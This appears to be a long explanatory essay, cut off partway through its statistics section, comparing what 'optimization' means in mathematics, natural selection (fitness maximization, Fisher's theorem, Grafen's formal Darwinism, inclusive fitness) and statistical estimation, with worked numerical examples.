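# What "optimization" means in evolution, statistics and machine learning

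## The general meaning of optimization

Optimization is the search for the best option in a set, meaning the one with the highest or lowest value of some numerical score. Mathematicians and engineers use the word in this sense. Biologists use it when they argue that natural selection has given a population the best of the available traits. Statisticians define many of their estimates as the value that minimizes some criterion. Machine-learning researchers train a neural network, which is a large adjustable formula for turning inputs into outputs, by repeatedly changing it to reduce its errors. These activities share much of their mathematics, but the word implies different things about the resulting organism, estimate or model in each field. An argument that moves from one field to another can therefore go wrong if it relies only on the shared word.

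### Options, objective and best option

An optimization problem consists of a set of options X and an objective function f, which assigns a number to each option. The task is to minimize or maximize that number, and maximizing f is the same as minimizing −f. In a minimization problem, an option b is optimal if f(b) ≤ f(x) for every x in X. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* represents each option as a list of numbers and uses constraints to narrow the set. In a standard example, included in lecture slides from Purdue University, an investor chooses how much to put into each asset. The objective is to minimize overall risk, and the constraints are the budget and a minimum return.

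"Best" here means best in the set X, so changing X can change the answer. There may be several best options, or none. For example, there is no smallest positive real number.

Giving every option a number also puts all of them in a single order. Phil Price (2021), in *is choosing your favorite an optimization problem*, argued that nobody can pick a favourite without such an order, and was surprised when several readers disagreed. An example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, discussed by Mongin (2000) in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives some support to their view. An employer wants the most intelligent candidate but has a test that cannot separate scores within 3 points of each other, so the employer decides near ties by years of experience. Candidate A scores 115 and has 7 years, B scores 117 and has 3, and C scores 120 and has none. The employer prefers A to B and B to C on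 experience, but C to A on intelligence. An objective function would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which no numbers satisfy. The employer's choices therefore do not maximize any function, though Mongin does not think the rule behind them is irrational.

### Problem, procedure, answer and claim

"Optimization" can mean a problem, the procedure used to try to solve it, or sometimes the resulting answer. A small example helps distinguish these meanings. Suppose the problem is to minimize f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x, where x can be any real number. The graph has two valleys. The deeper one has its floor at about x = −1.47, where f is about −5.44. This is the global optimum, the best option of all. The other has its floor at about x = 1.35, where f is about −2.62. This is a local optimum, which is better than every option near it but not the best overall.

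A parameter is an adjustable number. This problem has one parameter, x, while a large neural network has billions. The gradient is the list of slopes of f, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Gradient descent starts somewhere, computes the gradient, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The slope of this f is 4x³ − 8x + 1. At x = 2 the slope is 17, so a step of 0.05 times the slope moves x down to 1.15. There the slope is about −2.12, so the next step moves x up to about 1.26, and after more steps x settles at 1.35. Started at −2, the same procedure ends at −1.47.

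Both runs apply the same procedure to the same problem, but they return different answers, and only one is optimal. Someone who watched only the run from 2 could not tell that it had failed, because the slope at the end is zero and the steps shrink toward zero just as they do in the successful run. Showing that an answer is optimal therefore takes a separate proof, which is available for some problems. eCampusOntario's *Convex Optimization Problems* gives the theorem that any local optimum is also global in a convex problem (roughly, one with a bowl-shaped objective over a set of options with no dents or gaps).

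Each of the three fields has its own name for the quantity being optimized. In biology it is fitness, the expected reproductive success of a type of organism. If fast zebras leave 2.2 surviving offspring on average and slow ones leave 2.0, fast zebras are fitter, even in a year when bad luck leaves them with fewer surviving offspring than slow ones. Mean fitness is the average fitness across the population.

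In statistics, an estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. For example, a statistician might measure the heights of 100 people and use their average as a guess at the average height in the country. The average of the 100 heights can be defined by optimization, as the number with the smallest total squared distance from them.

Training loss is a model's average error on its training data, measured by a formula the researcher chooses. It differs from population risk, which is the average error the model would have over all data from the same source, including data nobody has collected. Gradient descent on a network's parameters lowers the training loss. In practice, engineers use a stochastic version, which computes each step from a random sample of the data because using the whole set would take too long.

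### A ray of light

The mathematical definition of optimization does not involve good or bad. The philosopher of biology Sober (1996) illustrates this with light in *Evolution and Optimality*. A ray bends when it passes from air into water, and by Fermat's law of least time it follows the fastest path between its two ends. A physicist can therefore find the path by solving an optimization problem in which the options are paths and the objective is travel time. Sober calls this "extremal thinking" and denies that it is optimization. The physicist does not treat any path as better or worse, and neither the light nor the water benefits from an early arrival. "Optimization" thus has an evaluative sense as well as a mathematical one, and an extremum alone satisfies only the mathematical sense.

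On his account, natural selection resembles the light only in that its laws hold regardless of any harm they cause. But the traits that selection produces spread because they are good for the individuals that have them. For example, running fast becomes common among zebras because fast zebras escape more lions.

One can also doubt whether light minimizes anything. Gaertner's *Huygens' Principle* derives the law of refraction without mentioning least time. In Huygens's wave theory of 1678, every point on an advancing wave front gives off a small circular wave, and the next front is the line that touches all the circles. When a slanted front meets the water, one end travels a distance v₁t through the air while the other end, already in the water, travels v₂t. These distances are sides of two right-angled triangles that share a hypotenuse h along the surface. So sin θ₁ = v₁t/h and sin θ₂ = v₂t/h,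 where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the ray before and after it bends. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the law, sin θ₁/sin θ₂ = v₁/v₂.

Gaertner adds a problem case for the principle of least time. Light that travels from a lamp to an eye by way of a mirror has not taken the quickest path, which is a straight line between the two. The principle gives the right answer only with an added rule that the path must touch the mirror. Gaertner was criticizing *The quest for optimality* (Schoemaker, 1991), which examined optimality as a principle across physics, economics and biology. Schoemaker replied that every theory needs boundary conditions, and that with this one Fermat's principle locates the point of reflection by very simple geometry. He also warned against taking the apparent optimality too literally.

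Schoemaker has the better argument about the mirror, because a minimum is always a minimum over some set of options, and the extra rule only specifies that set. The wave derivation is a stronger objection, because it shows that a description of the ray as a minimum can be entirely correct even though nothing in the physics compares travel times.

### The triviality problem

If "optimization" is used so loosely that anyone may choose the objective function after seeing the outcome, then every process optimizes something. The outcome always maximizes the function that is 1 for whatever happened and 0 for everything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which perfectly maximizes a function that returns 1 for whatever it does. For "this process optimizes something" to be a claim that could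 be false, one must be able to specify the objective independently of the outcome.

Looking at many choices instead of one can give the claim content. Mongin sets out a consistency condition from economics, which requires that an option chosen from a large set also be chosen from any subset that contains it. A diner who orders fish when the menu has fish, chicken and pasta, but chicken when it has only fish and chicken, breaks the condition, and no fixed ranking of the three dishes fits both choices. A defender could save the claim by treating "fish when pasta is available" as a separate dish, but with enough such redescription any behaviour meets the condition and the claim is trivial again. Even a diner who meets the condition without redescription may not be maximizing anything. Mongin distinguishes optimization as a principle that an agent applies from optimization as a theorist's description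 of the agent, and a proof that some function fits the choices supports only the description.

Another way is to state the objective first and derive a measurable prediction from it. Sober cites the biologist Ronald Fisher, who in 1930 asked what mix of sons and daughters would give a parent the most grandchildren. Under assumptions that include random mating, the answer is equal investment in each sex. Since human males die at a slightly higher rate, conceptions should favour males slightly and the numbers should even out by the end of parental care. William Hamilton later showed that with inbreeding, the same reasoning predicts an excess of females. Biologists can check these predictions against the sex ratios of many species, which were not used to choose the objective.

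A good fit between an optimum and the data is weak evidence of optimization when a process without an objective would fit equally well. Holme (2025) gives an example in *The eureka fallacy of optimization*. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf attributed the very regular pattern of word frequencies in texts to people's tendency to save effort, and Benoit Mandelbrot put the idea into equations. Herbert Simon then obtained similar distributions from a model of random growth without an objective. Holme thinks there is some truth in both explanations. Common words do tend to be shorter, but that correlation is too weak to account for so exact a pattern. He argues that anyone who explains something as optimization must show that optimization is happening, rather than assume it and fit the facts. That seems right, and it is stricter than requiring the objective to be named in advance.

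### Five questions

Asking whether a process "is" optimization usually settles little. It is more useful to ask the following.

1. *What varies?* In natural selection it is the make-up of a population, the share of each type, while any single zebra stays as fast or slow as it is. In training it is the parameters of one model. In the case of light, the physicist compares paths that the ray never took. The answer also fixes the set of options. Biologists who use optimality models expect the fittest available trait to evolve, and, as Sober remarks, they do not expect zebras to evolve machine guns.
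2. *What is the objective, and does it stay fixed?* A statistician can write the criterion down before seeing any data. The fitness of a trait may depend on how common that trait already is, and then the scores move as the population does.
3. *Does the process reliably improve the objective?* Gradient descent does so only if the steps are small enough. In the example above, a step of 0.5 times the slope, instead of 0.05, sends x from 2 to −6.5 and raises f from 2 to about 1,610. Natural selection comes with no guarantee of raising mean fitness.
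4. *Does the process stop at an optimum?* It may stop at a local one, or run out of time first. It may also never settle.
5. *Does the product itself pursue the objective?* The number 1.35 came out of a minimizing procedure and pursues nothing. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, draw this line for AI systems: they call what training shapes a system to do its "purpose", and what the system itself optimizes for, if anything, its "goal".

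Answering yes to one question does not mean the answer to the next is also yes. For example, the run that started at x = 2 had a fixed objective and finished lower than it began, but it did not reach the global optimum.

### Equivocation

There are good reasons for using one word across several fields. In *The Nature of Selection*, George Price (1995) wanted a single mathematical theory to cover both a shopper picking out apples and Darwin's natural selection. He defined selection, without reference to preference or decision, as any process in which the amount of each thing that comes through is non-randomly related to some property of the things. Because this definition fits a natural force and an agent's deliberate calculation equally well, a reader who infers from it that someone or something had a preference may be mistaken.

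Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. For example:

An optimizer acts on its surroundings to push them in a certain direction. Gradient descent is an optimizer, so it also acts on its surroundings in this way.

Each premise is true under a different sense of "optimizer". The essay *Two senses of "optimizer"* distinguishes a system that runs an algorithm to solve a computational problem from one that, like a human, robustly takes actions that push its environment a certain way. There are other definitions too, and Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". If the word means a system that runs an algorithm throughout the argument, the second premise is false, since a laptop can find the bottom of a valley in x⁴ − 4x² + x without acting on its surroundings. If it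 means a system that pushes on its environment, the first premise is no longer true by definition and needs evidence.

The conclusion might still be true of a particular system that runs gradient descent, but anyone arguing for it would have to supply the missing reason to think that running the algorithm in that system leads to action on the world.

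## Natural selection and the maximization of fitness

Many evolutionary ecologists, who study how organisms' traits suit their surroundings, assume that natural selection maximizes fitness. Most population geneticists, who model how genes become more or less common, doubt that it does so in general. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Birch traces part of this disagreement to the word "maximize", which is used for four different claims.

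### Four claims

A phenotype is an observable trait, or a set of them, such as running speed. A population is at a stable equilibrium when its mix of genes stays the same from one generation to the next and recovers from small disturbances. Birch's four claims are:

- MAX-A (mean fitness at equilibrium): a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum.
- MAX-B (mean fitness during change): away from equilibrium, natural selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness, even if something else keeps it from a maximum.
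- MAX-C (individual fitness at equilibrium): a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that gives it the highest fitness among the feasible ones.
- MAX-D (individual fitness during change): away from equilibrium, natural selection reliably moves a population towards a state in which every organism has that phenotype.

The "adaptive landscape" that geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932 combines MAX-A and MAX-B. Each location in the landscape is a possible mix of genes, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with that mix. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may be only local.

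Behavioural ecologists rely on MAX-C. They treat an animal as if it were trying to maximize its own fitness, without supposing that it has this aim. They work out which feasible behaviour would maximize its fitness and expect to find that behaviour in nature. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, still call this approach an "incredibly useful approximation". The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give it a mathematical foundation, and his results bear on both MAX-C and MAX-D.

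None of the claims entails another, as Birch argues in *Fitness maximization*. For example, selection might always move a population uphill but let it stop partway up. Or populations might come to rest only at peaks, even though selection often fails to take them there.

In the simplest model, all four claims are true. Suppose fast zebras always have fitness 1.0 and slow ones always have 0.9, each zebra has a single parent, and offspring run exactly as fast as that parent. If p is the share of fast zebras, W is their fitness and w̄ is mean fitness, their share in the next generation is pW/w̄. Since W is greater than w̄, the share keeps growing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the general result that, with constant fitnesses and no mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remains.

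### Three worked cases

The result changes if fitness depends on how common a trait is. Sober imagines lions that find herds by looking for dust. Fast zebras kick up more dust than slow ones, but once the lions arrive, they chase the slow ones. Running fast therefore helps the individual but harms the herd. As an illustration, suppose fast zebras have fitness 1.0 − 0.5p and slow ones 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the proportion of fast zebras in the herd.

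A fast zebra is always 0.1 fitter than a slow one in the same herd, so the fast type spreads until every zebra is fast (p = 1). Mean fitness is p(1.0 − 0.5p) + (1 − p)(0.9 − 0.5p), which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.4p. It falls from 0.9 when every zebra is slow to 0.5 when every zebra is fast, so the population ends at its lowest possible mean fitness, and MAX-A and MAX-B fail. But every zebra ends up with the fitter phenotype, as MAX-C and MAX-D require, since a lone slow zebra in the final herd would have a fitness of only 0.4.

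The opposite pattern can appear in organisms that carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The two copies may be different versions, called alleles. Suppose organisms with two copies of allele A have fitness 0.9, those with two copies of allele a have 0.2, and those with one of each (heterozygotes) have 1. Sickle-cell anaemia is a real example in regions with malaria, where one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria but two copies cause anaemia.

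While a is rare, nearly every copy of it is in a heterozygote, so it spreads. As it becomes common, more of its copies are in organisms that carry two, and the advantage disappears. Let p now be the share of A and q = 1 − p the share of a. With random mating, the standard formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the next generation's share of A as (0.9p² + pq)/w̄, where w̄ = 0.9p² + 2pq + 0.2q². The shares stop changing when copies of A and a have the same average fitness, which means 0.9p + q = p + 0.2q, so p = 8/9 and q = 1/9.

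Mean fitness there is about 0.911, the highest value that any mix of the two alleles can give under random mating. But about 79% of the organisms have two copies of A and about 1% have two copies of a, so about 80% lack the fittest phenotype. Selection cannot spread that phenotype to everyone, because heterozygotes do not breed true. MAX-A and MAX-B hold, while MAX-C and MAX-D fail.

The Hawk–Dove game is a standard model of animal contests. Two animals compete for a resource that raises fitness by 2. Hawks fight until one is injured, which lowers its fitness by 4, while doves only display and back away from a fight. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average 1 each. These payoffs are added to a baseline fitness that is the same for every animal.

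If h is the share of hawks, hawks get an average payoff of 2 − 3h and doves get 1 − h. Both get 0.5 at the equilibrium, h = 1/2. The mean payoff across the population is 1 − 2h², so a population of doves alone would average 1, twice as much as at the equilibrium. Selection therefore lowers the mean if the population starts with mostly doves and raises it if the population starts with mostly hawks. At the equilibrium, no animal could do better by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it satisfies MAX-C if "fittest" means fittest given what the others do.

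| Case | Mean fitness at equilibrium (MAX-A) | Mean fitness during change (MAX-B) | Individual fitness at equilibrium (MAX-C) | Individual fitness during change (MAX-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fitness | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Dusty zebras | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Heterozygote advantage | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Hawk–Dove | fails | fails | holds, given what others do | holds, given what others do |

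Mean fitness still rises in the heterozygote case because the two alleles in a heterozygote share one body and therefore one fitness. Any gain from the pairing is equal for both, whereas a hawk's gain from meeting a dove is the dove's loss. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) treats a symmetric payoff table, in which each type gets as much from the other as the other gets from it, as necessary for mean fitness to rise steadily in such models. That is slightly too strict, because constant fitnesses of 1.0 and 0.9 give an asymmetric table and mean fitness still rises. But symmetry is enough to guarantee the rise, and both the dusty zebras and the Hawk–Dove game lack it.

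### Genes in combination, branching and cycles

In the heterozygote case, the rise of mean fitness to a peak also depends on there being only one gene. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak. Birch reports that later work by Warren Ewens and Samuel Karlin supported Moran's conclusion.

Mean fitness can fall because inheritance breaks up combinations of genes. In a simpler example than Moran's, each organism carries one copy of each of two genes. The combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, while Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If mating is random, half the pairs consist of an AB and an ab. If their offspring inherit the two genes independently, half of those offspring are Ab or aB. A quarter of the next generation therefore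 has fitness 0.5, and mean fitness drops to 0.875, although no allele has become more or less common.

One could attribute that drop to inheritance instead of selection by using "natural selection" in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "focused" sense, which covers only one element of Darwin's process. The "capacious" sense covers the whole cycle, including inheritance, and an ecologist who wants to know where a population will end up has to follow all of it.

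Frequency-dependent selection can even take a population to a fitness minimum and hold it there for a time. Suppose some birds eat seeds of various sizes, and medium seeds are the most plentiful. At first, birds with medium beaks do best and spread. Once nearly every bird has a medium beak, they all compete for the same seeds, and birds with slightly smaller or larger beaks do better. The population is now at a local fitness minimum, even though selection favoured every step towards it. Theorists call this an evolutionary branching point, because the population may then split into groups that evolve in different directions.

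Some populations never settle into a stable mix of types. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats, and their mating strategies work like rock-paper-scissors. Orange males take females from blue males, blue males guard their mates against yellow males, and yellow males, which resemble females, sneak matings in the territories of orange males. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common, and once it becomes common itself, the type that beats it spreads. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described this cycle in 1996.

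In a simple model of this game, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The mean payoff is then 0 for every mix of types, however often one type replaces another. Each gene that spreads is better than its immediate rival, but these advantages do not accumulate into a better lizard. Birch uses cycles of this kind to argue against MAX-D.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

These cases seem to contradict Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he published in 1930 and compared with the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it cannot be negative. Wright and others took the theorem to show that selection drives populations toward higher fitness.

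With constant fitnesses and no mutation, mean fitness does behave this way. If half the zebras have fitness 1.0 and half have 0.9, the mean is 0.95 and the variance is 0.0025. One generation later the mean is higher by 0.0025/0.95, or about 0.0026. Fisher's wording leaves out the division by the mean. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that the change equals the variance exactly only if "fitness" is a continuous growth rate, which is how Fisher thought of it.

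Mean fitness falls in the dusty herd, so the old reading of the theorem cannot be right in general. Fisher knew this and constructed his own example of falling mean fitness in 1941. In 1972 George Price proposed reading the theorem as a claim about only part of the change in mean fitness, which makes it exactly true.

That part depends on what Fisher called the average effect of an allele. For organisms with two copies of each gene, write the fitness of an organism with alleles i and j as

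W_ij = β_i + β_j + error,

and choose the β values that make the total squared error across the population as small as possible. The errors average out to zero, so if P_i is the share of allele i, mean fitness is 2ΣP_iβ_i. Now let selection change the shares to P′_i, but keep the β values as they were. The resulting change in mean fitness is

2Σ(P′_i − P_i)β_i = σ²_A/w̄,

where σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that the average effects account for. This partial change can never be negative. The actual change can be, because the β values may also change. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) makes the same division for organisms with one copy of each gene.

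In the dusty herd, each type's fitness corresponds to the average effect. When half the zebras are fast, the fitnesses are 0.75 and 0.65 and the mean is 0.70. In the next generation, 53.6% are fast. If the two fitnesses had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.0036, which is the variance in fitness, 0.0025, divided by 0.70. But the extra dust lowers both fitnesses by 0.0179, so the mean falls by 0.0143.

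Biologists disagree about what the 0.0036 represents. Price described it as the change ascribable to natural selection, although he expressed reservations later in the same paper. Grafen and the biologist Steven Frank accept that description, while Ewens and Birch reject it. The zebra example supports Ewens and Birch. Selection made fast zebras more common, and the dust came from those zebras, so there is no good reason to attribute the gain of 0.0036 to selection and the loss of 0.0179 to something else.

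The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested a weaker description, that the partial change is what selection does in a constant environment. The "environment" then has to include the population's own mix of genes. In the heterozygote case, malaria stays equally common and each genotype keeps its fitness, yet the average effect of the allele a still falls as a spreads and its copies are paired with each other more often. Selection cannot act there without changing the "environment" in this broad sense. Birch concludes that the weaker description adds nothing to the known result that selection raises mean fitness when gene interactions and frequency dependence are absent. He does allow the theorem another use, which Ewens proposed. The partial change is the part of the total change that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

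Another option is to look for a different quantity that never falls. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) takes this approach for weak selection, because mean fitness can decrease under frequency dependence. Such a result would give evolution a direction other than increasing mean fitness.

### Formal Darwinism

Grafen argues in *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory* that population geneticists have misunderstood what fitness maximization means. He is interested in individuals, and in *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014) he denies that the term means a quantity that rises steadily as a population evolves. His Formal Darwinism project aims to prove links between changes in gene frequency and the solution of an optimization problem. The options in that problem are the phenotypes in a set X, and the objective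 function is an individual's expected fitness relative to the population mean.

The links depend on two further notions. There is "scope for selection" if some possible gene would become more or less common, even if no organism actually carries that gene. There is "potential for positive selection" if X contains a phenotype that selection would favour if some organism had it. Under his assumptions, Grafen proves the following:

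1. If every individual has the optimal phenotype in X, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all individuals fall short of the optimum by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and every gene frequency changes in proportion to the gene's association with fitness across individuals.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the optimal phenotype.

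The assumptions include fair inheritance, no mutation, and the same optimization problem for every individual. Grafen's first version also excluded frequency dependence and social behaviour. He later extended the links to social behaviour, using an objective function that counts effects on relatives, but kept the assumption of frequency independence.

Birch objects that having neither scope nor potential for selection is different from being at a stable equilibrium. The heterozygote case shows that each can occur without the other. At the equilibrium of 8/9 A and 1/9 a, no allele frequency changes, but there is still scope for selection in Grafen's sense, because a hypothetical gene that protected all its carriers against malaria without causing anaemia would spread. Suppose instead that every organism is a heterozygote. All of them have the optimal phenotype, so there is neither scope nor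 potential. Yet in the next generation, a quarter have two copies of A and a quarter have two copies of a, so mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.775 before selection raises it towards 0.911. The four links are true throughout, but they do not establish MAX-C.

They also do not establish MAX-D, because they describe one step of selection at a time, and successive steps may build on one another or cycle.

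In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte (2014) question whether Grafen's links between selection and optimality help behavioural ecologists. Ecologists assume that genetic obstacles to optimal phenotypes are rare or that evolution eventually overcomes them, but Grafen's links would hold even if such obstacles were everywhere. Grafen called cases like heterozygote advantage exceptional, but Okasha and Paternotte see no basis for this because interactions between genes are common. The success of optimality research might show that the obstacles are rare, but then that success, rather than the links, would justify the assumption.

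Other critics focus on frequency dependence. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, finds it implausible that in such cases selection maximizes mean fitness or anything closely related to it. Lehmann and Rousset argue that Grafen's account of maximization does not always agree with population genetics and game theory.

Grafen has conceded part of this. He wrote in 2014 that the way the links hold under heterozygote advantage seems to contain "an element of evasion". In *The formal darwinism project in outline: response to commentaries* (2014), he admitted some overselling and left open whether an optimization problem is the right way to represent design in organisms. But he maintained that something close to fitness maximization should be expected very generally, except in particular kinds of circumstances.

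In his companion paper, Birch offers a more sympathetic reading. If "equilibrium" means a state with neither scope nor potential for selection, a version of MAX-C is true, and the remaining question is whether populations tend to reach such states. That seems a fair description of what Grafen proved, but an ecologist needs an answer to that question.

Okasha and Paternotte suggest that, whatever the answer, the links could serve as conditions that any acceptable definition of fitness must meet. Biologists disagree about how to define fitness, and the third link alone would narrow the choice considerably, because any two objective functions that satisfy it can differ only by an added constant.

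### The streetcar theory

Grafen leaves mutation out, while the biologist Peter Hammerstein makes it central to his defence of MAX-C. In 1996 Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar. The streetcar may make several temporary stops that depend on genetic details, but new mutations can set it moving again. It reaches its final stop when no new mutation can move it, and Hammerstein argued that this stop will be a Nash equilibrium.

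The sickle-cell equilibrium is then only temporary. If a mutation produces a new allele that gives its carriers a fitness of 1 whichever allele it is paired with, their fitness is about 10% above the mean of 0.911, and the allele spreads until every organism has the fittest phenotype.

This argument supports MAX-C in the long run, but it does not show how often populations reach the final stop. To get there, the right mutation has to occur and the environment has to stay the same for long enough. The geneticists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman pointed out that a conflict in a newly colonized habitat may not last that long, so one should expect to find the population near a short-term equilibrium. Birch adds that the theory does not imply that selection alone tends to maximize fitness, since mutation is needed to remove the genetic obstacles. Mean fitness also need not be high at the final stop.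 In the Hawk–Dove game, for example, the streetcar stops where half the population are hawks.

### Which fitness?

Whether selection maximizes fitness also depends on how fitness is measured. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, explain that modellers usually assign a short-term fitness to each type and derive a longer-term outcome from it. Different measures can rank types differently. Suppose an organism gives birth at a rate of 0.2 a day and dies at a rate of 0.1 a day. It averages 0.2/0.1 = 2 offspring in its lifetime, and its lineage grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a day. If both rates double, lifetime offspring stay at 2, but the growth rate rises to 0.2. After a disturbance that kills much of the population, selection favours the faster type.

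The best strategy also depends on whether the environment varies. In one of their examples, a plant that germinates all its seeds every year does best while conditions are constant. But if germinating seeds leave no offspring in a drought year, a single drought wipes out this type. Keeping some seeds dormant is then the better strategy, although it produces fewer new seeds in a good year.

For social behaviour, the usual measure is inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Selection can favour an act that leaves the actor with c fewer offspring and a relative with b more if rb > c, where r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2, so selection can favour giving up one offspring if a sibling gains three, because 1/2 × 3 is greater than 1.

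Wild and West work through a model of dispersal that separates this measure from mean fitness. Offspring compete for a fixed number of places, either at home or in another group. Those that leave home die on the way with probability μ. If a share z of offspring leave, the competitors for each place fall in proportion to 1 − μz, and average fitness is

[(1 − z) + z(1 − μ)]/(1 − μz) = 1.

Mean fitness is 1 at every dispersal rate, so selection cannot change it. Selection still acts on dispersal, because an offspring that leaves frees a place for which its relatives can compete. In a population where no offspring leave, leaving raises inclusive fitness if relatedness to the competitors at home is greater than μ.

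Biologists still dispute whether inclusive fitness is the right measure. Fromhage and colleagues proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the costs and benefits an organism receives from its social partners. Wild and West reply that this measure alone does not predict the direction of selection, and that crediting an animal with both the help it gives and the help it gets counts some offspring twice.

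*Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (Birch, 2019) accepts that inclusive fitness often fails as an exact predictor of gene frequencies, because it requires adding up the separate effects of each animal's behaviour, and real effects often interact. For example, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position and so benefits less from other animals' calls. But if a mutation raises the probability of calling by only a small amount δ, the direct effects are proportional to δ and the interaction is proportional to δ², which is small enough to ignore. Biologists can therefore use inclusive fitness to tell whether a small change improves a phenotype. How often organisms reach the optimum is a separate, empirical question.

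### Optimality models and adaptationism

To build an optimality model, biologists specify the available phenotypes and the fitness of each, find the fittest, and compare it with the phenotype in nature. They usually leave genetics out. Grafen named this omission the "phenotypic gambit", a bet that one can explain how traits evolve without knowing the genes behind them. Biologists make this bet because they lack the genetic data for most complex traits.

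Adaptationism is the broader claim that selection is usually powerful enough for the fittest available phenotype to evolve. Sober distinguishes it from the weaker claim that selection is important. Nobody has a good explanation of the vertebrate eye that leaves out selection, for example, but this does not show that every feature of the eye is the best available.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked adaptationist research in their "spandrels" paper of the late 1970s. A spandrel is a roughly triangular space that appears wherever arches support a dome. Builders may decorate the space, but they did not build the arches to create it. Similarly, the human chin seems to be a by-product of the structure of the jaw, so explaining it by its advantages would be a mistake. The chin was not selected for, meaning that its effects do not explain why people with chins left more offspring. Gould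 and Lewontin still agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. Sober points out that the jaw itself may be optimal, in which case the chin is no evidence against adaptationism.

The biologist John Maynard Smith noted in 1978 that longer leg bones make an animal faster but also break more easily. Legs that were both long and strong would be best, but they aren't possible, so an optimality model includes only long, weak legs and short, strong ones, and the optimum is whichever is fitter. A mechanical constraint like this only determines which options are available, but genetic constraints are a real problem for adaptationism because they can keep the fittest available phenotype from spreading, as in the heterozygote case.

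Steven Orzack and Sober argued in 1994 that biologists can test adaptationism trait by trait. For leg length in zebras, a biologist would first establish which lengths are available and how strength declines with length, then estimate how speed and fractures affect reproduction. The biologist should use those estimates to calculate a specific best length, without using the length that zebras actually have, and should check the calculation's assumptions separately. A match between the calculated and actual lengths in one species is a single data point, so it helps to repeat the comparison in species with different predators or terrain, as biologists have done with Fisher's argument about sex ratios.

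Even after several good matches, biologists would still be relying on the phenotypic gambit. Birch argues that optimality models are valuable as sources of credible hypotheses, but that such a hypothesis does not count as knowledge until biologists know whether the trait's genetics allow it. A well-supported optimum can also guide research into those genetics, because selection reaches a fitness maximum only under special conditions. If a population is at a maximum, those conditions probably held in its past.

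The last step is to compare the optimality model with one that also includes nonselective influences, such as chance and genetic constraints. Sober represents the optimality model as y = ax and the richer one as y = bx + cw + dz, where y is the trait, x is selection, and w and z are other influences. The richer equation becomes the simpler one if c and d are zero, so it can always fit the data at least as well. The data count against adaptationism about the trait only if the extra terms improve the fit significantly. Judging significance means weighing fit against simplicity, and Sober notes that scientists do not fully understand why simplicity should matter.

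## Statistical estimation: minimizing a criterion and being a good estimator

In statistics, "optimal" can describe an estimate or an estimator. An estimate is optimal if it minimizes or maximizes some criterion calculated from the data. An estimator, the rule that produces the estimate, is optimal if its errors compare well with those of other rules across all possible data sets. Ronald Fisher called estimates "optimum" if they maximize one such criterion, the likelihood. Stigler recounts in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2007) that Fisher chose this name before he had a proof of their merits that he himself found satisfactory.

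### Estimates that minimize a criterion

Suppose five parcels took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15 days to arrive. The least-squares estimate of the typical time is their mean, 5, which minimizes the total squared distance. The number with the smallest total distance, without squaring, is the median, 3. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a general class that includes both. An M-estimate is the value of θ that minimizes

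ρ(x₁, θ) + … + ρ(xₙ, θ),

where ρ is a penalty that the statistician chooses. One of Huber's penalties grows with the square of a small distance but only in proportion to a large one, which limits the pull of an extreme value. If the change comes at a distance of 3, the estimate for the parcels is 3.25. The answers 5, 3 and 3.25 are all exactly optimal, each for a different criterion, and the five delivery times alone give no reason to prefer one criterion to another.

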